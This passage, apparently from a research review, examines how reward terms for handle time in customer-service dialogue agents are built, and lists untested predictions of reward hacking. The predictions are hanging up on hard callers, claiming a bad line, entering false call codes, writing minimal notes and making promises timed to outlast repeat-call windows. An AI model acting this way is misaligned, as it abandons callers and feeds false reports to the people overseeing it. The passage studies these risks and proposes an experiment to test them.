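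Handle time has the weakest coverage of the three targets. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a dialogue system on one reward for completing the task efficiently and another for drawing positive emotion from the user. These roughly correspond to resolution, handle time and satisfaction, but the system gets credit for a completed task, so a user who gives up doesn't count as a success. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* penalizes its model by up to 1 point for length, on the same scale as separate, equally weighted terms for quality, following policy and using tools. Because the penalty is capped, a call that has reached the cap loses no more points by running longer, and the model can gain at most 1 point by being brief. A per-minute penalty could grow without limit.

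No experiment here lets a learning agent end a call early, with a reward that counts a caller who gives up as a success, so the last section's prediction that it would hang up on the hardest cases first is untested. The predictions that it would claim a bad line, send callers to another number, write one-line notes, enter false call codes and make promises designed to outlast a repeat-call window are also untested. None of these studies gave a system control over who receives a survey, or rewarded one for keeping customers who want to cancel.

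The conclusions about practices that need human motives are just as untested. Nobody in these studies checked whether a system would stretch its after-call work, call itself or retaliate against a company. Some of this would be easy to check. Researchers could train the same model twice on simulated broadband faults, once with a penalty for each minute of the call and once without, and count how often each version ends the call before the fault is fixed. The simulated customers would have to give up at realistic rates, which call centers rarely measure.
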